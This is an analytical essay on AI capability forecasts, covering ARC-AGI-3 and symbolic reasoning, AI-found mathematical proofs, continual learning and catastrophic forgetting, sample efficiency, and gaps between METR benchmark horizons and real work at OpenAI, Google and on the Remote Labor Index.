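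But Marcus's usual argument was that engineers would have to add this ability. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* summarises it as the view that GPT's ridiculous mistakes prove it lacks a specific world-modelling skill, and that it will stay deficient until someone works out how to add that skill. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (April 2026), Marcus cited a study of robots that supports this view. A system with a built-in symbolic planner solved a three-block puzzle 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best purely neural system. It also solved 78% of puzzles with a fourth block, while the neural systems solved none.

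The standard harness did not include a planner, and Astra wrote its shorthand there as ordinary text. Marcus replies that OpenAI has revealed little about how the system works and may have built in something symbolic. That is possible, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 had already translated games into algebra in July. It is less likely that both companies secretly added the same component. Marcus seems to have been right that AI would need symbolic models of the world, but wrong that language models could not learn to write them.

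He also asks how robust the ability is, which the games don't test. In ARC-AGI-3, the same action in the same state always has the same result and each level has a fixed goal, so a short list of rules can describe a game completely. Such a list doesn't describe a negotiation or a hospital ward, where people react differently each time and may disagree about what counts as success.

### Whether models only recombine what they have read

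The doubt about original mathematics is much older than language models. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" that stitch together pieces of text they have seen, based on how often those pieces occur together. In April 2026 *ARC-AGI-3* similarly described models without added reasoning as limited to memorising their training data and filling in between examples. It put paradigm-shifting innovation well out of reach of even the best reasoning models.

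A month later, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős published in 1946. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

The problem is to place n points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Erdős used a square grid. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between two grid points is a sum of two squares, and some numbers can be written as such a sum in several ways. For example, 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7². If every order and sign is counted, each point well inside a large grid has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 puts those 16 points exactly one unit away.

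To get more neighbours, write each grid point as a complex number a + bi, where i² = −1. The prime 5 then splits into (2 + i)(2 − i), and 13 splits into (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Choosing one factor of each gives a point at squared distance 65:

(2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i

(2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i

Each further prime that splits like this doubles the number of choices, so including 17 gives 32 neighbours. But the next such primes are 29, 37 and 41, and the grid has to grow ever faster to fit the distances they produce. The number of neighbours therefore rises without limit, but more slowly than any fixed power of n, even n^0.001. Erdős conjectured that no other arrangement does fundamentally better.

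OpenAI's model replaced the complex numbers with larger number systems. A complex number has two components, but a number in these systems has 2d components, where d can be large. In a suitable system, one small prime splits into d pairs of factors instead of one pair, which gives 2^d choices without requiring ever larger primes. Usually, the complexity of such systems grows so quickly with d that this advantage disappears. But since the 1960s, number theorists have known of infinite sequences of systems, called class field towers, whose complexity grows slowly enough to preserve it. The proof uses these systems, then projects the resulting many-dimensional grid onto the plane while keeping the chosen distances equal.

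Both the number of points and the number of neighbours now grow exponentially with d. As a made-up example, suppose there are n = 1,000^d points, each with 2^d neighbours. Since 2 is about 1,000^0.1, each point has about n^0.1 neighbours, however large n becomes. Erdős had conjectured that the number of neighbours could not keep growing as a fixed power of n, even a very small one.

The model's proof combines Erdős's construction from one field with class field towers from another. Much of the best human mathematics also recombines existing ideas in this way, so calling the proof a recombination would not distinguish models from people. The proof is strong evidence against the claim that models can only produce slight variations on what people have written. Mathematicians had mostly expected the conjecture to be true, so a model that merely followed the literature would have tried to prove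 it.

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about polynomial maps. These take each point to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in the old ones. For example, (x, y) → (x + y², y) keeps every area the same size, and you can undo it by subtracting y² from the first coordinate. The conjecture was that if a polynomial map changes all small areas or volumes by the same nonzero factor, it has a polynomial inverse. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions.

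Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the example is extremely quick to check but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. Even with terms of degree three at most and coefficients of only −1, 0 or 1, there are 3^60 (about 4 × 10²⁸) three-dimensional maps to try. The model must have had some way of narrowing the search to promising ones.

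The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about how evenly the prime numbers are spread, settled a far more famous problem than either of these. Because Alpöge guided the work, the proof is weaker evidence of what a model can come up with by itself. According to Anthropic, however, an internal Claude model had found the core of its algorithm for 3-SAT a month earlier with no human input. Models can therefore produce important mathematical ideas without a mathematician's guidance.

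In all these cases, people had already stated the problem precisely. ARC Prize distinguishes solving such problems from inventing new ideas. It says that AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them, and it is designing ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, to test invention. The distinction is not very sharp, because solving an old problem often requires a new idea. But the results of 2026 provide little evidence that a model can think of questions that keep mathematicians busy for decades, as Erdős was famous for doing.

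### From past limits to the next one

Many people conclude from this record that AI will pass the next supposed limit too. In *AI #197*, thezvi says that anyone who gives a fixed list of what AI will do reasons from a bad premise, because models keep gaining abilities that nobody had considered.

The obvious objection to expecting the remaining limits to fall is that they are the ones that have resisted so far. Suppose critics name 100 limits. Eighty are soft, and half of the remaining soft ones fall each year. The other 20 are hard and never fall under present methods. After three years, 70 limits have fallen, and only 10 of the 30 that remain are soft. Despite the 70 that fell, any one of those 30 is more likely to be hard than soft, and its chance of falling in the next year is only one in six.

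This objection is good but incomplete, because the limits that were passed had also been selected for difficulty. The designers of each ARC-AGI test looked for tasks that were easy for people but that the best models of the time could not do. Models still passed all three tests, each faster than the one before. The original took more than five years, ARC-AGI-2 about sixteen months, and ARC-AGI-3 about six months. If mostly hard limits were left, one would expect the pace to slow.

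Some of the remaining gaps, though, are older than the ARC-AGI tests. Researchers have known since the late 1980s that neural networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones, and a problem that has lasted nearly four decades is more likely to be hard than one that a test exposed six months ago. Some of the sceptics' predictions have also held up. At the end of 2024, Marcus bet the policy researcher Miles Brundage that AI would not manage ten specific tasks, and in September 2026 he knew of no system that had succeeded at any of them. People tend to remember the failed predictions better, so the record looks more one-sided than it is.

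The record also gives little evidence about which method will overcome the next limit. Models without added reasoning kept doing badly even on the original puzzles, so ARC Prize was right that larger models of the old kind would not be enough. It was wrong only if it expected the gap to last. Someone can therefore expect the next limit to be passed soon and still doubt that scaling alone will be enough.

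Past progress is stronger evidence about gaps that resemble the ones AI has already closed. Games and proofs can both be checked quickly, and a model can learn from the results. *ARC-AGI-3* predicted that reasoning models would succeed wherever they had enough knowledge of a field and an exact check on the answer. Mathematics fits that prediction well. The games have an exact check, but they partly contradict the prediction because Astra knew nothing about them in advance. Passing these two limits is therefore good evidence about other problems with a quick and reliable check, even very hard ones, but much weaker evidence about work whose results take years to judge.

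## Whether AI can keep learning after training, and from as little experience as people

When a game in ARC-AGI-3 ends, GPT-6 Astra loses whatever it worked out and starts the next game with the same parameters. A person would come away a slightly better player. Critics of current AI name this gap, the lack of continual learning, more often than any other. Continual learning means acquiring lasting knowledge and skill from experience after release without losing what was there before.

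Many of them also complain about sample efficiency, or how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A system could have either ability without the other. It might keep learning after training but need a thousand times as many examples as a person, or it might learn something from a single example but forget it the same day.

### Why developers stop the learning at release

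Developers adjust a model's weights (most of its parameters) in large batches before release and don't change them afterward. Praising a chatbot's answer doesn't change its weights, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. When a chatbot seems to remember a user, the software is usually retrieving information from a separate database.

AI models stop learning after training partly because developers choose to stop them. If every conversation changed the weights, hostile users could teach a model to be racist, and even friendly ones would gradually undo its training. Gabe Goodhart, who works on AI at IBM, says in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that businesses trust static models because what worked yesterday should work today. Privacy is another obstacle. *RADE* (2026) notes that researchers have recovered memorised text from language models. A model that learned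 from one company's files might therefore reveal them to another.

But developers who wanted to update a model constantly would still run into catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns a new task gets much worse at its old ones. This can happen even in a network with two weights, whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In task A, the input (1, 1) should give 2, and the network has learned this with both weights at 1. In task B, the input (1, 0) should give 3. Because the second input is zero, training on B changes only w₁, raising it to 3. The network now outputs 4 on task A. Weights of 3 and −1 would get both tasks right, but training on B alone leaves w₂ at 1.

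If the developer alternates between the two tasks, a remedy called replay, the weights settle at 3 and −1. The damage also depends on how much the tasks overlap. If B had used the input (1, −1), training on it would have moved the two weights by equal and opposite amounts, and the answer to A would not have changed.

The brain seems to use something like replay. Complementary learning systems theory, which James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed in 1995, holds that people have a fast memory and a slow one. The hippocampus stores a new experience immediately, using neurons that overlap little with those used for other memories. It then reactivates the experience many times, mixed with others, so that the neocortex can learn it gradually without overwriting older memories. A language model's weights resemble the slow memory, but the model has no equivalent of the fast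 one.

### The comparison with an employee

In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel argued that models can't do most office work because they don't keep learning after training. In Patel's view, employees are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and improve with practice, and much less because of raw intelligence. Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts and pick out clips, and rated their work 5 out of 10. Human editors got better by noticing what the audience liked. A model could pick up Patel's taste during a session, but lost it when the session ended.

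Patel says written instructions don't solve this. He compares them to teaching the saxophone by sending a student home after one failed attempt and giving notes on what went wrong to the next student, who then tries to play Charlie Parker without having practiced. Sutskever later agreed on the podcast that the lack of continual learning is a serious obstacle.

The saxophone example may suit the essay's argument too well, because playing the instrument is a physical skill that nobody can put into words, whereas an editor's preferences can at least partly be written down. Greenblatt made a related objection in a reply to the essay, suggesting that ordinary fine-tuning (further training on examples of the job) with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve the podcast tasks, and that nobody had yet turned this into an easy product. Greenblatt thought models learn less from feedback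 than people do because they are worse at judging whether their own work went well and learn less from each attempt, though both are differences of degree. Greenblatt also thought that something other than weakness at learning on the job was holding models back on most useful tasks.

### Long context, notes and frequent retraining

Patel gives the best version of the opposing case in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. People argue that if a new employee takes six months to become productive, those six months of experience could be put into a model's context window, the text it can take into account at once.

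Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or 2 million in 1,000 working hours. Several companies already offer context windows of one to two million tokens, which is fairly close. But an AI agent gets through text far faster than a person. If a task of an hour or two takes a million tokens, as Ord guessed, an agent would fill the window in an afternoon.

An agent has to summarise its work when its context window fills up. *When Memories Get Good* points out that the notes an agent keeps between sessions work the same way, since in both cases the model compresses information for a later copy of itself. Developers already train models to do this well, and the essay predicts that the results will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. In 2025, Patel found that Anthropic's coding agent would sometimes undo an improvement after summarising, because the summary had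 left out the reason for it. Better summaries would fix many such cases, but they would not help with skills that are hard to describe.

Frequent retraining might let AI keep learning after its initial training. In a reply to Patel, a forecaster who co-wrote *AI 2027* said developers could add a round of fine-tuning every week, and eventually every day, using more and more data from real work. The forecaster gave continual learning a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. Patel had given a 50% chance that by 2032 AI would learn any office job as easily as a person does.

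*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) directly compares keeping notes with retraining. The study used eight methods to teach Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, three unrelated skills one after another: using software tools, answering questions about finance, and answering questions about biology. Each skill had 500 examples. One method, GEPA, repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions without changing its weights. It raised the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain was gone after the biology stage. So a system can forget badly even when its weights don't change. The test put GEPA at a disadvantage, though, because a single set of instructions was carried from stage to stage. An agent with a separate file for each job should forget less.

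Notes did better when the agent's earlier actions changed what it faced next. A written playbook and fine-tuning both beat the untrained model however long the chain of tasks was, but both succeeded less often on longer chains.

### How the prediction for 2026 stands

In August 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said there was some evidence that continual learning was easier than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

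Patel, at least, is not satisfied. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), posted on 24 November, says that models still lack basic learning capabilities, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be Patel's video editor. Douglas could reply that agents now work for long stretches from their own notes, which the word "satisfying" is loose enough to allow. But if the word means what Patel meant, an assistant that is much better at a job after six months in it, the prediction has less than four weeks left in the year to come true.

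Patel's change of mind in November nevertheless led to an earlier forecast. Patel now thinks AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030, having previously given even odds that AI would learn on the job by 2032. Patel reasons that AI can take over AI research without being able to learn like a person, and then discover how to learn that way.

### Changing the weights without losing the old skills

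Replay, which mixes old examples into new training, works well when the old data are available. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model in stages to help manage a computing platform. Without protection against forgetting, the model ended up further from the right answers than a program that copied the answer to the most similar training example. With replay, it did nearly as well as a model trained on all the data at once. *CLaaS* (2026) applies replay to a model in use, training it on past experience from that use along with new results.

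Other methods restrict how the weights can change. Elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, adds a penalty to the new task's training:

λ Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of a weight after the old task, Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Changing a weight therefore adds a larger penalty if the old task depends on it more. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes all the old weights and trains a small addition to them. For a square block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the addition can be the product of two thin blocks with 65,536 numbers in all, 0.4% as many as in the full block. This takes little compute and is fairly safe, but Transformer notes that it can't handle large changes of skill.

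Some of the forgetting has a specific cause. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, froze different parts of models during further training to see which ones contributed to forgetting. Forgetting was concentrated in the output embeddings of tokens that were rare in the new text. An output embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to score a token as a possible next word. Training a model on Korean, for example, may spoil its scores for words that hardly occur in the Korean text. A small change to the training procedure, which needed no old data, removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of the eight settings, in models of up to 12 billion parameters. Repairing the embeddings after training recovered less than 5%.

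A model can also serve as its own teacher. In one such method from the Qwen study, training kept the model's answers close to those it would have given before as it learned each new skill. This was the only method that left all three skills at or above their starting level. Methods of this kind struggled with facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, because they also kept the model close to answers that had become wrong. Reinforcement learning adapted best to the changed facts, but errors in the reward easily disrupted it.

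*An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that examined its own failures in mathematics, found a pattern of activity that distinguished the answers it never finished, and edited its weights to weaken that pattern. It then scored 6.6 points higher on 490 new problems. The edit corrected a bad habit but did not teach the model any new mathematics.

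These are all small models, and researchers disagree about what to expect from large ones. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) cites experiments in which forgetting got worse as models grew from 1 to 7 billion parameters. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Andrew Lampinen argues that larger models should forget less, because the changes for different tasks overlap less in a wider network, as with the input (1, −1) above, and because pretraining helps more as models grow. Lampinen also points out that developers train every large model in several very different stages, which could not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the previous one.

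Larger models may lose more points in some experiments only because they start with higher scores. Lampinen's argument from the training stages is strong evidence that engineers can manage forgetting when they plan each stage, mix the data and check the result, but it is weaker evidence about a model that updates itself on whatever a customer sends it.

### Networks built to keep learning

Google's Titans design gives a frozen main model a small memory network whose weights change during use. The memory updates most when its prediction was badly wrong. Nested Learning, a later Google framework, replaces the split between fast and slow memory with a series of parts that update at different speeds. The fastest follow the immediate context, slower ones keep more stable patterns, and the deepest hardly change. A prototype called Hope predicted text better than a standard transformer and did well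 at finding details in long documents. Goodhart thinks this approach reduces interference with earlier learning but does not solve forgetting.

Sutton told Sequoia Capital that forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backpropagation. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues published the algorithm in *Nature* in 2024, after finding that ordinary networks gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. They gave a network a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell apart two of the 1,000 kinds of object in the ImageNet photographs. The network's accuracy was 89% on an early task but only 77% by the 2,000th, about the same as that of a network with no hidden layers.

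Their remedy is to keep replacing the units that contribute least. For each unit the algorithm maintains a running average

u ← ηu + (1 − η)|h| Σ|w|

where h is the unit's activity, the sum is over its outgoing weights, and η, just below 1, makes the average change slowly. Every so often the algorithm picks a unit with a very low u, gives it fresh random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The new unit doesn't disturb the network's answers at first, but it is ready to learn. With this change the network went on learning new tasks without the decline.

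The ImageNet experiment measured accuracy only on the current task. The network could still learn the 2,000th pair of objects, but the experiment didn't test whether it remembered the first, so this result alone doesn't justify Sutton's confidence about forgetting. Lampinen adds that standard features of language models, such as normalisation layers and weight decay, already reduce the loss of learning ability.

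Lampinen thinks researchers have spent too long trying to prevent damage. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts picks up the next one faster, and may come to understand the earlier ones better. Language models have learned a huge number of tasks, but they learn new fields much less efficiently than that experience should allow.

### Words heard and words read

At 2,000 words an hour, a person takes in about 200 million words by adulthood. The best models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* calls this close to a millionfold difference, which is true at the top of that range. With LeCun's figure of 30 trillion tokens, the difference is 150,000-fold.

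Many people consider the comparison unfair because a baby inherits the results of evolution, while a new network starts with random weights. Patel replies that the genome holds about 3 gigabytes, while the best models take up terabytes, so evolution can't have passed down a trained network and more likely passed down good rules for learning. That seems right, but a small genome can still build in useful assumptions, and childhood adds many more. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues disguised the pictures in a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise ladders, keys or monsters. Players then needed more than 20 minutes to finish the game, up from under 2.

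Children also see, hear and touch things. Patel estimates that all of this input amounts to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which would make the gap much smaller. But blind and deaf people miss much of it and are just as intelligent. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* makes the same point, and considers whether children learn faster because they can choose what to explore. In theory that could explain the whole gap, although what children actually choose to look at is not very instructive.

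Perhaps the fairest comparison is between an adult given a new task and a trained model given the same task in its context. The gap can disappear here, as it did when Astra needed fewer moves than people in unfamiliar games. In November, Patel still named quick mastery of a new video game as a key human advantage. That is out of date for small puzzle games, but it may well hold for a large commercial game that takes weeks, because the model would have to retain what it learned.

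Larger models need less data, so some people expect scale to close the gap, since the brain has perhaps 20 times as many connections as the best models have parameters. Patel uses a scaling law to argue that it can't. With N parameters and D tokens of training text, the law is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

DeepMind's 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla estimated α at about 0.34 and β at about 0.28. When a developer divides computing power optimally between N and D, the parameter term is β/α, or 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large model would remove the parameter term, so the data term could grow by a factor of 1.82 with no increase in loss. The developer could then cut the text by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, which is far less than 150,000.

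This is the best argument that more parameters alone will not make models as sample-efficient as people. But it assumes that developers train the model on ordinary text roughly once, which they don't have to do if text is scarce.

### Training on a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition since 2023, tests language models trained on little text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) limits one track to 100 million words and another to 10 million, and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the rules allow ten passes through the text and unlimited computing power. Several of the strongest entries in 2025 were trained to fill in missing words from the context on both sides, instead of only predicting the next word. The winner of one 10-million-word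 ranking adjusted which words it hid as training went on.

In BabyLM's first year, the organisers reported that the winning entries scored higher on the competition's tests than models trained on trillions of words. The tests mostly cover grammar, and a typical question is which of two nearly identical sentences is correct. The result suggests that much of the extra data is unnecessary for learning grammar. A ten-year-old who has heard 100 million words can also plan a birthday party and spot a weak excuse, but BabyLM provides no evidence that a model could learn that much from the same text.

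AI's need for more experience than people may not matter for common kinds of work. A developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so it can afford to have hundreds of experts write examples for each skill and let the model attempt every task thousands of times. Patel is concerned about work that can't be repeated. For example, a model can't run the same election a thousand times to find out which speech won it. Greenblatt expects AI to automate AI research before it matches the best people at learning on the job. In that case, low sample efficiency wouldn't prevent the automation of AI research, and AI could then work on improving it.

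### Results that would settle it

The office-job test of Sutton's claim could also test continual learning in general if the organisers allowed weekly fine-tuning and extended the job from one month to six. If the agents kept pace with the new employees and could still do in month six what they had learned in month one, present methods would be enough. Giving the agents a second job afterwards would test for Lampinen's kind of learning. If they have it, they should learn the second job faster than agents that hadn't done the first.

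A failure would be strong evidence against current methods only if larger models, bigger memories and more frequent retraining all made no difference.

One test of sample efficiency would be to give a developer 200 million words, recordings of what a child sees and hears, and unlimited computing power. The developer could generate extra text, but only with models trained on the same material, because any other model would indirectly add trillions of words. If a transformer trained this way could reason and learn new subjects like an ordinary adult, the gap between AI and people would have come from how developers used their data. If more computing power stopped helping well below that level, even after developers tried many ways of reusing the data, people would almost certainly have a way of learning that present methods lack.

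## Whether benchmark gains carry over to work that is hard to check

Nobody has run an office-job test like that, so evidence about AI's performance at ordinary work comes from benchmarks and from the few companies that publish records of their own use. The two sources give very different pictures. METR's November 2026 update estimated that the best public models can complete checkable tasks of up to 27 hours, yet OpenAI's agents still fail most of the company's own research tasks of four to eight hours.

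Some critics conclude that benchmark trends are real but overstate general progress. Most benchmarks and most reinforcement learning need tasks that a computer can mark, so developers train models hardest on the work that is easiest to measure. Epoch AI gave this kind of warning about its own finding that progress had accelerated. *How to game the METR plot* argues that time horizons have a similar problem, because developers are trying to improve on the kinds of task METR uses.

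### What benchmark tasks leave out

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin discusses five differences between METR's tasks and real ones, all of which METR had pointed out itself. A computer can score METR's tasks. They involve no other people or agents, they rarely limit resources or penalize a single mistake heavily, and their surroundings hardly change unless the AI changes them. Moving a company's payroll to new software differs in nearly every respect. Colleagues keep editing the records during the move, the old system can be down for only one night, and one wrong field may leave people unpaid.

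Kwa and colleagues broke these differences down into 16 factors and gave every task of a minute or longer a "messiness" score. Witkin notes that no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of these tasks, and argues that METR should have made this its main result. But those models date from early 2025 or before, and a forecast depends more on how fast success rates are rising than on how high they were at one time. Kwa and colleagues found no sign that progress on the messier tasks was slower or had levelled off.

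Witkin also distrusts the human timings. METR had around three successful attempts per task, mostly by people its staff knew. It paid them by the hour, which seems to reward slowness, but bonuses for finishing fastest largely offset this. On a task that took four hours on average, someone earning $100 an hour gained $100 by taking an extra hour, but lost a $400 bonus if somebody else then finished fastest. Errors in the timings would affect the length of the horizons much more than the doubling time, as ErnestScribbler found. Witkin's point about memorised answers is more serious for the trend, because about a third of the task families he could identify had public solutions, and newer models may have seen more of them.

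In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects to the 50% success rate. He thinks unreliability is the main problem with generative AI, so he wants to see the same graph at 95% or 99%. METR has explained why it can't draw one. If 2% of the tasks are broken or unfair, even a perfect model scores only 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon is zero. That is a good reason not to publish the number, but it doesn't show how models would do at the success rates Marcus asks about.

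How useful a 50% success rate is depends on whether anyone can recognise success. If a quick test shows whether a program works, a user can run the agent three times and get at least one working version 87.5% of the time. This assumes the attempts fail independently, which they often don't, because models fail some tasks every time. If the job is to choose a research direction, three attempts may produce three directions and no way to tell which is right. Marcus's objection is therefore much stronger for work that is hard to check.

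METR accepts a good deal of this criticism. One of its staff, Sydney Von Arx, has complained that people read too much into the graph, as the journalist Derek Thompson notes. METR also says that a three-year time horizon would not mean an AI could replace a person on a three-year project. Most projects that long require collaboration, but none of METR's tasks do.

A measured time horizon can also understate what agents can do. Cotra points to agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler in early 2026. These jobs would take a person weeks or months, far longer than the horizons METR was measuring, and the agents did them imperfectly but better than most people expected. Both jobs are exceptionally well specified, because detailed standards define what a browser or compiler should do. So a single horizon may be too short for very well-specified work and too long for messy work.

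### Constant gap, widening gap or missing ability

People who agree that AI performance on real work lags behind benchmarks can still make very different forecasts. Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 8 hours on benchmark tasks and 15 minutes on real ones, and the benchmark horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

If the gap is constant, AI will be able to handle 8-hour tasks in real work after five doublings, which would take 18 months. The critics would be right that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real work now, but the trend line would still give the right rate of progress, with each milestone predicted too early.

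If the gap is widening, the real-work horizon grows more slowly. With a doubling time of 7.2 months, it would reach 8 hours in three years. By then the benchmark horizon would be over 8,000 hours, and the ratio between the two would have grown from 32 to 1,024.

The remaining possibility is that judgment is a separate ability that current training does not improve. Models would then get better at the routine parts of a job, but little better at choosing what to do or telling whether they had done it well.

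"Widening" here means a growing ratio. Lewis's objection that capability has no natural scale applies to gaps too. If both horizons double, one from 8 hours to 16 and the other from 15 minutes to 30, the ratio stays the same but the difference doubles.

A single measurement of the gap is compatible with all three possibilities. In December 2025, eWeek reported in *OpenAI Unleashes FrontierScience for AI-Fueled Scientific Reasoning* that GPT-5.2 scored 77% on olympiad-style science questions and 25% on open-ended research tasks. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes that it cannot yet do so, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. Both results describe models at one point in time, so the same tests would have to be run on later models to show a trend.

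### Records from inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published the most useful series of this kind. Its researchers use coding agents all day, and an AI classifier reviews the sessions, estimates how long each task would have taken a person, and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI found that between March and October 2026, the success rate doubled on tasks of two to four hours and nearly tripled on tasks of four to eight hours.

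In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares figures like these with what the benchmarks predict. He uses the 80% horizon, the length of task that agents complete four times out of five. He estimates it at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting upward for impossible requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google, which published a similar chart when it released Gemini Argon. He predicts the horizon by converting a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a METR horizon, using the rule of thumb that five index points double the 80% horizon. The predictions are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times too long. The horizon predicted in the original *AI 2027* scenario, a well-known forecast of very fast progress, was more than 100 times too long.

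Part of this gap comes from how people define task length. METR counts the hours a newcomer would need, and on one set of jobs newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long an OpenAI researcher would need, it would count a nine-hour METR task as 30 minutes to an hour and three quarters. The unexplained gap would then be between twofold and sevenfold. Naam allows up to a factor of ten for this difference, which would leave a roughly threefold gap, still substantial but less than two doublings.

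Naam also claims, more boldly, that the gap is growing every month. He bases this claim on OpenAI's 80% horizon, which grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. One can check this against OpenAI's success rates for March and October, using METR's formula for time horizons. For each month, the success rates on tasks with typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours determine the 50% horizon h and the slope β, which together give the 80% horizon.

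| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| Slope β | 1.0 | 0.66 | |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index rose at 16.4 points a year, so by Naam's rule horizons should have grown about 3.8-fold in those seven months. At 50% success they grew 2.6-fold, so the gap widened by a factor of about 1.4. At 80% they hardly grew, and the gap nearly tripled. Naam seems to be right about the 80% horizon, but at 50% the gap grew slowly, if at all.

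The 80% figure is also fragile, because it comes from extending a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a quarter of an hour. If agents had succeeded at 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the same calculation would have given an 80% horizon of 28 minutes instead of 16, even though the agents had done worse. In the real data, agents improved more on long tasks than a fixed slope would predict, and this lowers the formula's estimate of how well they do on short ones. Success rates on tasks of 10 to 30 minutes would be a much better basis for Naam's claim than any fitted curve.

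### The changing mix of tasks

Another problem with using OpenAI's records to measure a trend is that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved. OpenAI warns of this, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the study.

A shift toward harder requests can hide progress. If researchers made equal numbers of requests to monitor training runs (79% success) and to write the code that serves models to users (25%), overall success would be 52%. If agents then improved by ten percentage points at both, and researchers responded by making three quarters of their requests about serving code, overall success would fall to about 49%.

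The bias could just as well run in the other direction. In its September study, OpenAI reported that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level work, which would lower the success rate. But it also found that technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work agents do best, had grown notably. Without success rates for a constant mix of work, nobody outside the company can tell whether the true improvement was faster or slower than the published one.

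The September charts also left out every task whose outcome the classifier could not determine. Critics of benchmarks are asking about this kind of work. If agents do worse on it, then even these records of real work overstate their performance. In the same study, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

The differences between kinds of work don't fit the simplest version of the critics' theory. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Agents answered technical questions successfully 72% of the time, but succeeded at only 29% of tasks that involved building environments for training and testing models. If checkability mattered most, code should have had the highest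 success rate, because a computer can test whether serving code runs and how fast, while a status report is much harder to mark.

The classifier may overrate work that is well written. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. The coding tasks may also depend more on knowing a huge private codebase, in which case the agents do poorly on them mostly because they lack knowledge about OpenAI. Either way, much of the gap between benchmarks and OpenAI's daily work seems to have little to do with judgment.

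### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index avoids the problem of a changing mix by using a fixed set of projects. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released it in October 2025. It contains 240 paid projects that freelancers had already completed, including product designs, animated videos, architectural plans, small games and data analyses. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

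When the index came out, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects, or six. Anthropic's Fable 5, which was out by July 2026, reached 16.1%, or about 39. Marcus had guessed that Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, would score under 20% and perhaps under 10%. If Fable 5 is a fair stand-in for Mythos Preview, he was right about 20% but too pessimistic about 10%.

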